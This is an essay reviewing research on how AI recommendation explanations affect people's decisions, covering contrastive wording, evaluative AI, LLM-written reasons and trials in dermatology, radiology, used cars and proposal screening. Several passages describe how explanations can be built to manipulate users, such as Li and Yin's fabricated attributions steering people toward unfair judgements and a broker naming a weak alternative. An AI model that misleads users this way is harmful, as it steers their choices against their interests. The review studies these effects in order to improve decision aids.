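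Some people resist this kind of guidance. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, reanalysed a similar game in which a robot raised its voice and waved an arm to emphasise selected explanations. They sorted the 51 players into four groups by how they traded. The 16 who followed the suggestions most closely earned the most, while a group of 11 tended to trade against the suggestions in the first half of the game and did worst. Fukuchi and Yamada propose a weaker nudge for such users.

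A hostile designer can use a model of the user just as effectively as a helpful one. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained a user model for each of four tasks, with data from 42 to 80 people per task. They then used the models to find feature attributions that would push new participants towards a chosen answer while still appearing to support the AI's prediction. In one experiment, they tried to make decisions unfair, for example by leading people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners. In three of the tasks, participants' decisions were significantly more unfair on at least one measure than with ordinary SHAP or LIME explanations. In the other experiment, they tried to help participants, and accuracy rose significantly in three of the tasks. Participants in both experiments rated the altered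 explanations about as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones.

Li and Yin invented the numbers in their attributions, so their explanations of the AI were false. A designer who can only select true features has less room to steer people, but the study doesn't measure how much less. It shows that a few dozen people's past decisions can be enough to learn how to steer others, and that user ratings may not reveal the steering.

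### More informative advice, worse decisions

In Guo and Spiess's model, readers can't look anything up, but most people choosing a plan can, and what they see first affects whether they do. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyse a perfectly rational person who gets advice from an AI, decides how much effort to spend on finding out more, and then acts. They measure the payoff of the final action without subtracting that effort.

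In one of their examples, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. No treatment has a payoff of 0 in every case.

| Patient's condition | Probability | Payoff from treatment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low risk | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | +3 |

Without AI, investigating is worth the doctor's effort. The doctor treats 86% of severe patients, 44% of low-risk patients and only 1% of those whom treatment would harm, for an average payoff of 0.364. When an AI identifies every severe case without error, the doctor treats those patients at once. Treatment would harm two thirds of the remaining patients, and investigating them is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor treats none of them. The average payoff falls 17.6% to 0.300 because the low-risk patients miss a treatment that would have helped them. The doctor is better off after counting the effort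 saved, but the patients are worse off on average.

Better advice can therefore make decisions worse before it makes them better. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the payoff is 5.36 without advice, falls to 4.42 with a rough signal, and rises to 5.72 when the AI reveals everything. The rough signal discourages the person from checking for themselves, but doesn't tell them enough to make up for it. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states of the world, whatever the actions and payoffs. With three or more states, it can happen in some kinds of problem but not in others.

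Making advice easier to interpret can lower the payoff for the same reason, since people absorb more of it and then check less. These results are theoretical and concern advice in general, and Chen and colleagues didn't test them on people. But like that advice, a highlighted feature reaches users before they decide whether to look further. Suppose a site shows that medicine is cheaper under plan A, and the user stops reading before finding that the plan doesn't cover the hospital they need. The site may have picked the best single feature for someone who would see nothing else, but not for someone who would otherwise have read on. To find out which kind of user it has, the site would need to record which plan people choose and what they open and compare after seeing the highlighted feature.

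## How should the explanation be worded?

Once the system has identified the medicine as the deciding difference between the two plans, its explanation can describe plan A alone, compare it with plan B, or mention what plan A does worse. It can also leave out the recommendation and give the evidence on both plans. Researchers have studied all of these forms, but several studies measured only what people thought of the text, not how well they chose.

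### Comparing with the option the user would have picked

A contrastive explanation compares the recommended plan with an alternative. If there are only two plans, the alternative is the other one, but a site with thirty plans has to choose which to compare with plan A. Many methods use the runner-up in the system's ranking, which the user may never have considered. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead predicts what the user would have picked and compares the AI's choice with that.

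In their task, people choose the best of seven exercises for an invented person. Natalie, for example, is 62, exercises little, wants more muscle and flexibility, and likes indoor group activities. The system produces its explanation in four steps:

1. The AI scores each exercise on intensity, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an expert's rankings, and picks the best.
2. A second model predicts what an untrained person would pick. It scores exercises in the same way, but its weights come from 100 answers by 20 people who worked without AI.
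3. The system subtracts the predicted choice's weighted scores from those of the AI's choice, feature by feature, as in the difference calculation for the two plans.
4. GPT-4 turns the differences into text. It has instructions to open with anything the alternative does better, then list only the points on which the AI's choice is better and connect each one to what the person wants.

In Natalie's case, participants read that many people would choose resistance training but the AI suggested pilates. One version of the explanation first acknowledged that resistance training is better for building muscle, then gave flexibility as the reason for pilates. The one-sided version listed everything in favour of pilates, including its gentle intensity and indoor group classes. According to the system's scores, only flexibility favoured pilates over resistance training.

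The researchers analysed the answers of 628 people, who did five cases alone, then fourteen with or without AI help, then five more alone.

| Help in the fourteen cases | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
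| Contrast with the person's own choice, shown after they chose | 43% | 59% |

People who had read contrasts with the predicted choice later scored 8 percentage points higher on their own (0.4 of a question out of five) than people who had read one-sided explanations. While they had the AI's help, the two groups did about equally well (56% and 58% correct), compared with about 31% for people without AI. The contrasts therefore taught people something about exercise but didn't improve the decisions they made with the AI. The final test came in the same session, so we don't know whether this kind of learning would last a year, until someone next chooses an insurance plan.

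The experiment can't show which part of the wording helped, because the contrastive text left out shared features, included drawbacks and showed a second option all at once. The choice of alternative seems to matter, since a contrast with a random exercise did little better than a one-sided explanation. But a gap like the one between 47% and 41% would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The researchers also removed people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI help, but apparently not from the group without it. This makes the comparison with no help less reliable than the comparisons between explanations.

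Some of the text on the screen was also doubtful. The system made claims such as "Many people would choose resistance training for Natalie" even in the random version, where it drew the exercise by lot. These claims sometimes lacked support in the predicted version too, because whenever the predicted human choice matched the expert's, the system named the exercise that the human model had ranked second. The two choices matched in 60% of cases when the researchers tried both models on 50 new characters.

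Participants who rejected the AI's suggestion were also more likely to pick an alternative if the explanation had named it, and they picked it about as often when it had been chosen at random. A broker could exploit this by naming a weak alternative. Suppose plan C is identical to plan B except that its premium is $300 higher. "We recommend plan B rather than plan C because its premium is $300 lower" is true and contrastive, but the user still ends up with the wrong plan.

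The contrast didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes either. The AI was wrong in four of the fourteen cases, and in those the researchers had the system show an even worse alternative, so people who compared the two had good reason to prefer the AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues leave open whether people would follow wrong advice less often if the alternative were the better option.

### Trade-offs and drawbacks

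A shop can use the same kind of comparison for a whole range of products. *Explaining Recommendations Based on Feature Sentiments in Product Reviews* (Chen and Wang, 2017) describes a system for cameras and laptops that puts the best match for the user's stated preferences at the top and sorts other good matches into four groups. Each group has a heading that compares it with the top product, such as "better values at effective pixels, weight, price, but worse value at screen size".

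To write the headings, the system marks every product as better or worse than the top one on each attribute. It then finds large groups of products that share a combination of marks. It gives priority to groups that improve on attributes the user cares about and that differ from those already picked. A user who thinks the top camera is too heavy can go straight to the lighter ones and see what they would give up.

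The marks record the direction of a difference but not its size, so a camera that costs $5 more and one that costs $500 more both have a "worse value at price". In the same style, plan B would have a better value at premium but worse values at medicine and dental care. This description is accurate and includes the deciding feature, but the user can't tell whether the medicine outweighs the premium unless the explanation also gives the two amounts.

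Chen and Wang compared two versions of this design with 94 people. The older version used only product specifications, and the newer one added opinions extracted from customer reviews. In one experiment, 52 people used both versions, each to shop for a different type of product. They rated the information in the newer version more useful (4.29 against 3.90 out of 5) and spent longer with it (7.3 minutes against 5.0).

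In the other experiment, 42 people chose a product with the older version and then reconsidered with the newer one, and 20 of them switched. The researchers count the 20 new choices as better, but the only evidence is that people changed their minds when invited to reconsider. A fair test would need a second group that reconsidered with the older version.

Both versions stated trade-offs, so the study supports adding customers' opinions but doesn't test the trade-off wording. As evidence for the wording, Chen and Wang cite earlier research in which grouped headings inspired more trust than a list with a separate explanation for each product.

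In the film study by Ahmad and colleagues, people preferred purely positive explanations to ones that ended on a drawback. However, the positive texts gave three good points and the others only two, so the drawback also replaced a good point. People were told to judge the style and clarity of the text, not whether the film suited them, so their ratings didn't measure whether a warning about violence was useful.

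The trust question was whether the system would recommend films the participant would like. Mentioning a drawback lowers that expectation, as it should. One participant complained that a negative ending removed any wish to watch the film, but that would be a good result if the drawback were graphic violence and the viewer hated it.

Ahmad and colleagues limit their advice to choices with low stakes, since a viewer can stop watching a bad film. They cite a hotel study in which people responded well to two-sided explanations and a restaurant study that found no significant difference. An insurance plan is more like a hotel booking than a film, because the user can't easily leave it. The order may matter too. The exercise texts opened with the drawback instead of ending with it, but neither study compared the two orders.

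### Evidence on several options instead of a defence of one

An explanation that mentions a drawback of the recommendation still defends it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks decision aids should often stop defending recommendations. He calls contrastive explanation persuasive because it gives evidence for the machine's choice and against every other option. A user who prefers another option learns why the machine rejected it, but not what might make it a good choice. The user also gets no help comparing two options that the machine rejected.

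The exercise experiment gives this argument some support. Earlier studies had found that people follow wrong advice less often if they make their own choice first. This benefit didn't appear in the group that chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation aimed at the person's own answer was more persuasive.

Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which narrows the options to a plausible few without recommending one. The user picks an option to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. He sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible conditions. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against.

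He bases the design on research into how experts decide. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one explanation of a problem did badly, and those who kept an open mind about all the explanations did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on one explanation and then looked for evidence against it.

For the insurance user, such a display would list "covers your doctor" under both plans, so the user could see that this feature favours neither. But the user would have to weigh everything else without help. The designer would still decide which evidence to list and how to word it, so a broker could slant this display as well.

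Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach will probably take more effort. He recommends it for fairly important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about. Choosing a health plan fits that description. His paper argues for the idea without testing it. The only evidence he gives that people want it is a survey during a talk, in which three of more than 100 people preferred a friend who announces an answer to one who comments on their ideas.

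*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested the idea in two experiments, comparing evidence for and against each option with a recommendation plus an explanation, and with an explanation alone. People shown the evidence decided more accurately than people given a recommendation and followed wrong advice less often, but they rejected correct advice slightly more often. They also relied more on the evidence and less on what they already knew. That helps if the evidence is complete, but it could hurt an insurance user whose system has no information about the medicine.

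*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes an experiment that compared the same three approaches and found that the evidence did not slow people down. The paper's own test uses a stricter version of the proposal, which shows the evidence only to users who ask for it and so can help only them. Buçinca and colleagues cite a related fact-checking result, in which people followed a language model's wrong answers less often after reading both why a claim might be true and why it might be false.

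### Letting a language model find the reasons

In the exercise study, GPT-4 only described the differences that another program had calculated. A language model can also generate the reasons itself, but then the designer needs a way to separate good reasons from those that merely sound good. In *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) reward the model for reasons that help predict what a person will like.

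Their system, RecPIE, recommends places on Google Maps. For each person and place, a language model reads the person's past visits and writes one reason why the place would suit them and one why it wouldn't. A second model reads both reasons along with other data and predicts the person's star rating. The language model then receives a reward of

R = 1 / (1 + |predicted rating − actual rating|)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one that is a star off scores 0.5. RecPIE's two models are trained in turn, so that the first learns to write reasons that the second can use. RecPIE reduced the typical prediction error by a little over 3% compared with the best of 21 other systems on each measure.

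People also preferred RecPIE's explanations in a study with 566 participants. Each participant imagined having visited ten listed places, read five explanations for a new one and picked the most informative. They chose RecPIE's 61.5% of the time and the runner-up's 16.6%. They chose those from a version of the language model without the prediction reward only 9.1% of the time, so the training changed how the text came across. But the participants were judging reasons for an imaginary person, and they didn't choose a place to visit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures how plausible and relevant an explanation seems.

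The reward doesn't measure whether a reason helps someone choose. Suppose an insurance site trained such a system on the ratings that customers give their plans after a year. Only one plan in five covers the user's doctor, so "it covers your doctor" would be a good sign that the user will rate a plan highly. If plans A and B both cover the doctor, training would encourage that reason for both because it helps predict their ratings, even though it wouldn't help the user choose between them. To reward reasons that help people choose, the designer would have to score how well a reason distinguishes the options the user is considering, or better, how well people choose after reading it.

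Ratings also reflect what customers notice. If most of them judge a plan by its premium, a reason that cites the premium will predict their ratings well, even if the medicine costs them more.

RecPIE writes a reason against every place it considers, which could help users directly. For a café in Mountain View, it suggested that a customer who likes polished, efficient places might find the crowds and events too noisy. A platform could show customers this reason next to the positive one. It could also show them only the positive reason and keep the negative one for its own predictions, and the training would work equally well.

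The reasons are closer to faithful than text that a model writes after a prediction is made, because they feed into the prediction. But the researchers estimate that the reasons receive only about 39% of the weight that the second model gives its inputs. The rest goes to numerical data about the person, the place and past visits, which the on-screen text doesn't describe.

### Four explanations for plan A

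Here are four true explanations for recommending plan A. The reader is the same user as before, who has seen both premiums and can look up doctors and dental care, but doesn't know what the medicine costs.

| Kind | Wording | What it tells the user about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "We recommend plan A because it includes dental care." | Nothing, since both plans include it |
| Attribution-based | "We recommend plan A because, compared with the average plan, it gains $800 by covering your doctor and $200 on your medicine." | Nothing, since it leaves out plan B |
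| Contrastive | "We recommend plan A rather than plan B because your medicine costs $1,500 a year less." | The deciding difference |
| Contrastive with the drawback | "Plan A's premium is $600 a year higher than plan B's, but your medicine costs $1,500 a year less, so we recommend plan A." | The deciding difference and the main point against plan A |

After reading the arbitrary explanation, the user looks up plan B, finds that it has dental care too, and sees no reason to pay $600 more for plan A.

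The attribution-based explanation is more dangerous because its figures look ready to use. A careful user finds that plan B also covers the doctor and crosses out the $800. The remaining $200 for the medicine doesn't make up for the $600 higher premium, so the user picks plan B and loses $1,000. The $200 is correct, but it isn't the saving compared with plan B.

With the contrastive explanation, the user can subtract the $600 from the $1,500 and see that plan A saves $900 on these two features. Without it, someone who hasn't looked at the premiums may think plan A saves the full $1,500, and may stop trusting the site after discovering the higher premium.

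The last version gives both figures, so the user can redo the sum if the prescription changes.

### Rules for the wording

The evidence for these rules varies in strength, and some rest on arithmetic alone.

- Compare the recommendation with the option the user would otherwise pick. In the exercise experiment, this taught people more than a one-sided explanation did. A site could ask users which option they prefer instead of predicting it, but participants who had to choose before they saw the AI's advice felt less competent and less free.
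- Give the size of each difference in units the user can add up, measured against the named alternative. No experiment described here isolates this rule, but the insurance figures show how a correct $200 can lead to the wrong plan.
- If the decision is hard to undo, state the main drawback even if users would rate a purely positive text higher. Putting it first is a reasonable guess, given the complaints about negative endings in the film study.
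- Calculate the differences first and have the language model only phrase them, then check the result. One of the researchers read all the explanations GPT-4 wrote for the exercise study and found few errors, mainly confusion over whether a character preferred to exercise indoors or outdoors.
- Mention what other people choose only if records show that they do.
- For important choices that leave time to think, consider showing the evidence for and against a few options without recommending one. People in the 2024 experiments decided more accurately this way than with a recommendation and an explanation, at the price of ignoring a little more good advice.

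## Do explanations improve decisions when the AI is sometimes wrong?

The four explanations above all supported the better plan, but real systems sometimes recommend the worse one. To test whether explanations help overall, researchers give one group a recommendation alone and another group the same recommendation with an explanation. They also need separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

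Earlier trials gave little reason to expect explanations to improve decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites five studies in which people who got wrong suggestions from an explainable AI decided worse on average than they would have alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. In one, AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions made no further difference. In the other, which covered 106 experiments, people working with an AI did worse on average than the person or the AI would have done alone, whichever was better. In the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues on guessing occupations, highlighting gender words made people 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI, but McCombs School of Business'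 *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that they were no more accurate when they did so. The newer trials mostly test explanations written by language models.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. The study first appeared as a preprint, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Nature Medicine published it in August 2026. Each person judged 12 photographs, once with the AI's help and once without. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about 10 and wrong about 2.

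One group saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. Another also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the answer, and a third saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The last group read a reason written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Without help, people were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's help added or subtracted.

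| Help from the AI | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reason | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. The differences in the first column were not statistically significant, so written reasons may not have improved overall accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, accuracy fell significantly more among people who read a reason than among people who saw only the answer.

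The reasons seldom described features that were absent from the photograph. More often, they cited signs of melanoma that were only partly present or hard to make out. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the written reason was that its two halves didn't match. Harmless moles can be lopsided too, so this reason has the same flaw as "Plan A covers your doctor".

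A separate model classified the mole, and GPT-4V then wrote a reason for whatever answer that model gave. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, written reasons most clearly outperformed similar photographs and heat maps among the explanations that the dermatologists had rated poorly. Lay readers were therefore probably responding to something other than medical quality. Xu and colleagues suggest that fluent prose made the answers feel plausible, but they didn't vary the fluency to test this.

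### How the AI's accuracy changes the result

The overall effect of an explanation depends on three numbers:

change in accuracy = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

Here p is the share of cases in which the AI is right. The gain is how many percentage points the explanation adds to people's accuracy when the AI is right, and the loss is how many it takes away when the AI is wrong. Both are measured against showing people only the AI's answer.

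For the written reasons, the gain was 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points and the loss was 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points. The AI was right in five cases out of six, so the overall change was

(5/6) × 4.8 − (1/6) × 6.5 = 4.0 − 1.1 = +2.9 points

This matches the difference between 7.7 and 4.8 in the table. The reasons did more harm per case when the AI was wrong than good per case when it was right, but the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a similar point about AI help in general in Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. She says a wrong model hurt people more than a right one helped them, but they improved overall because the model was very good.

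The change is zero when p = loss / (gain + loss), which here is 6.5 / 11.3, or about 57.5%. The next table applies the same gains and losses to AIs of different accuracy.

| AI accuracy | Answer alone, compared with no AI | Answer and written reason, compared with no AI | Added by the reason |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 | −0.9 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 80% | +4.0 | +6.5 | +2.5 |
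| 90% | +6.3 | +10.0 | +3.7 |

At 60%, the explanation looks slightly helpful, but people would do better without the AI. A trial that compared only the two AI groups would not show this.

These figures depend on people reacting to a worse AI as they did to this one. But people might notice a worse AI's mistakes and follow it less, as may have happened in the stock-trading game when the forecasts were no better than chance.

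The formula also counts every mistake equally. Most of the AI's benefit in the mole study came from helping people recognise harmless moles, which saves them worry and perhaps an appointment. Missing a melanoma is much more serious than mistaking a harmless mole for one. A designer can account for this by multiplying the gain and the loss by how much is at stake in each kind of case.

Suppose users of the insurance site react to explanations as these people did. Following good advice saves a user $300, and following bad advice costs $1,000. An explanation is worth 4.8% of $300, or $14.40 per user, when the site is right, and costs 6.5% of $1,000, or $65, when it is wrong. Explanations therefore save users money on average only if the site is right more than about 82% of the time. At 83.3% accuracy, explanations would save the average user only about a dollar.

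### Used cars

The study by Mishra and colleagues found a smaller loss. Its 240 participants had experience of buying or assessing used cars but weren't professional dealers. Each saw 16 listings and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts set the correct answers. The AI, GPT-5.1, judged 75% of the listings correctly, and half the participants also read its reasons.

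| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.9 points, which matches the formula (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3). The improvement was statistically significant in the preregistered test, which was only for an effect in the expected direction, but it would be borderline in a test for effects in either direction. The drop in overruling could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from this trial whether explanations made people worse at catching errors.

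The study also gives no sign that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, since explanations did not increase agreement with one significantly more than with the other. Even the group with the most information was correct in only 66.9% of its decisions, while someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%. When people do worse than the AI, almost anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their score.

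The trial also tested another way of revealing the AI's reasoning by showing half of the participants in each group two extra verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications. The researchers had arranged the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, but participants still took agreement as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed, showing them increased the share who followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but reduced the share who overruled wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

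Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could share the same mistakes. An insurance site could give a similar impression of independent support by showing that its "value score" and "coverage score" both favour plan B, when neither includes the cost of the medicine.

### Doctors

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The doctors saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. On the four main conditions, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without help, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it.

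This may be evidence that expertise protects people from bad explanations, but the doctors also had little accuracy to lose. They were right about one case in nine, so their accuracy couldn't fall by 21 percentage points, as lay people's did when they read a written reason for a wrong answer.

The researchers also tested 320 medical students on the same task. They called a participant "deferential" if that person got cases right only when the AI was right, and found more deferential participants among the students than among the doctors. This supports the idea that experience helps. But a doctor who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and then gave a different wrong one would also count as deferential, so the measure mixes deference with lack of skill.

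Written reasons raised the doctors' accuracy by 8.1 points less than the AI's answer alone did. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, but according to the preprint, a gap that large would arise by chance about 27% of the time. The results therefore don't show that adding reasons is worse than giving the answer alone. Reasons did help the doctors judge their own reliability, since their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI.

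The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short case descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of text from GPT-4: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

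| Text from the AI | AI accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The accuracy for the list counts only its top diagnosis. The ranges separate cases where the AI gave a correct explanation from cases where it gave a faulty one, but every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step group came with a faulty explanation.

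Radiologists who read the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 points more often than those who read its short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them recognise the AI's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often when the AI put them at the top of a list, which supports this conclusion. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely with the short answer as with the reasoning, so better error detection doesn't explain the 7.2 points.

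Some of the difference may come from GPT-4's diagnoses, which also changed when it was asked to reason step by step. It got 16 of 20 cases right instead of 15. If radiologists follow about 91% of correct diagnoses, the extra correct case could raise their average by up to 4.5 percentage points. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI's diagnoses and explanations were correct. Reasoning no longer had a significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all three texts were equally right or wrong, but this excluded some of the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

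The two groups being compared had only 23 or 24 radiologists each, and the data are compatible with an advantage of 0.3 to 14.2 points. The short answer also sometimes included a brief reason and averaged 63 words, so the trial partly compares a short explanation with a long one. Length alone can't explain the result, because the list was slightly longer than the step-by-step reasoning and helped least.

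The list did poorly, but it was only a partial test of Miller's proposal to show people several options. It ranked its diagnoses from most to least likely, so it still recommended the top one. It also didn't let the radiologists choose a diagnosis and ask for the evidence against it.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

The trial closest to ordinary office work took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Its 72 expert and 156 non-expert screeners decided which of 48 health proposals should go forward. One group worked alone, another saw whether GPT-4 would pass or reject each proposal, and a third also read GPT-4's reasons.

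Accounts of the results have changed over time. *The Future of Decision-Making*, an early write-up from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, calls the version with reasons "particularly effective" because screeners were more likely to follow the AI when it gave reasons, not because they chose better proposals. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that the reasons influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise.

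A later paper from the project, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but that adding reasons to the bare recommendation brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the newest version of the paper as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not.

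In both the 2025 and 2026 accounts, therefore, the reasons were no better than a bare recommendation. The accounts differ on whether screeners who read reasons still did better than screeners without any AI. The newest version, in which they did not, is the sensible one to follow, though it would help to know what changed in the analysis.

The harm came mainly from recommendations to reject. Screeners who read a reason were especially likely to follow these recommendations, and they turned down more proposals that an expert panel would have passed. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that they passed fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected, so the reasons made them stricter without making them more accurate.

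Okoone also reports that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw reasons, compared with 54% in the group that never saw its recommendations. This seems to conflict with the claim that reasons increased compliance. Reasons could have made screeners follow more rejections and fewer approvals, leaving overall agreement about the same. Rounding may also hide a small increase.

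"Better" in this trial means closer to the judgement of four experts. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded, and experts may overlook an unusual idea, as an AI does. The published accounts don't give how often GPT-4 agreed with the panel, so we can't apply the formula to this trial.

An experiment from May 2026 varied how persuasive the AI's explanations were. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *LLM narrative explanations don't boost human decision accuracy*, the explanations made people rely more on the AI but didn't make them significantly more accurate than seeing its predictions alone. More persuasive explanations may also have made it harder to tell which predictions were right. This fits the MIT Solve result, but a short summary is weak evidence for the details.

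### Why both kinds of result can be true

The same data can support a positive or a negative report. In the mole study, accuracy was 2.9 points higher overall with written reasons than with the answer alone, but 6.5 points lower when the AI was wrong. Someone who wants the highest average score might report the first number, while someone worried about undetected errors would report the second.

Trials also differ in how accurate the AI is compared with the people using it. The AI was more accurate than lay people at judging moles, and more accurate than every group of radiologists, so people in these trials could improve just by agreeing with it more often. If the AI were less accurate or the users more skilled, agreeing more often could lower their scores.

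Skill also matters within a single trial. In the mole study, the deferential participants had been right 65.8% of the time without help, compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. Part of this gap comes from how they sorted people. Anyone who correctly judged at least one of the two cases the AI got wrong counted as non-deferential, and skilled people are more likely to do that.

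An explanation can also do more than win agreement if it tells people something they don't know or something they can check. A radiologist can compare each step of the AI's reasoning with the scan. A lay person may see that a mole is lopsided, but not know how often harmless moles are lopsided too. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies and found that explanations had reliably helped people detect deception, but that most kinds added little to what people could already work out when judging the sentiment of a text. Chan similarly found that explanations could improve decisions when they complemented information that only the people deciding had, although participants tended to undervalue the explanations.

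By this reasoning, the insurance user should gain more from an explanation about the medicine than from an equally persuasive one about the doctor. None of these trials tested that. They varied whether people saw an explanation, or what form it took, but not whether its facts distinguished the options.

Whether an explanation improves decisions also depends on which errors do more harm. According to Okoone, the MIT Solve researchers suggest that explanations that make people more willing to reject could be useful in fraud detection or quality control. A bank may accept extra checks on honest payments to stop more fraudulent ones. In a competition looking for unusual ideas, wrongly rejecting a proposal does more harm than wrongly advancing one, because a weak proposal can still fail at a later stage, while a rejected one is not reviewed again.

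## When does an explanation help a person notice an AI error?

Written reasons in the mole study made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and the used-car trial found no clear change. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that many trials found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone guessing the calories in a photographed meal gains little from the AI's guess for each ingredient, because those guesses are just as hard to judge. On this account, an explanation helps people notice errors if it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out themselves.

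### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat reliance on AI as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. Relying on the AI takes no effort, but the person bears the consequences when it is wrong. Solving the task alone or checking the AI's answer takes effort. People tend to choose whichever option seems to offer the better balance between effort and the consequences of an error.

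As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an insurance site picks the wrong plan one time in five, and a wrong plan costs the user $1,000. Following the site blindly then costs $200 on average, so a check that catches every error is worth up to $200 of the user's time and effort.

| Effort of comparing the plans alone | Effort of checking with the explanation | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
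|---:|---:|---|---|
| $50 | $20 | Checks | Checks |
| $400 | $350 | Follows the site | Follows the site |
| $400 | $20 | Follows the site | Checks |

The explanation reduces overreliance only in the last row, where the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. As a formula, a check is worth making if

effort < e × q × L

where e is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the share of its errors that the check would reveal, and L is the loss from following a wrong answer. The table assumes that q is 1.

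Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit. Some groups also saw the AI's path as a coloured line, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The line made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.

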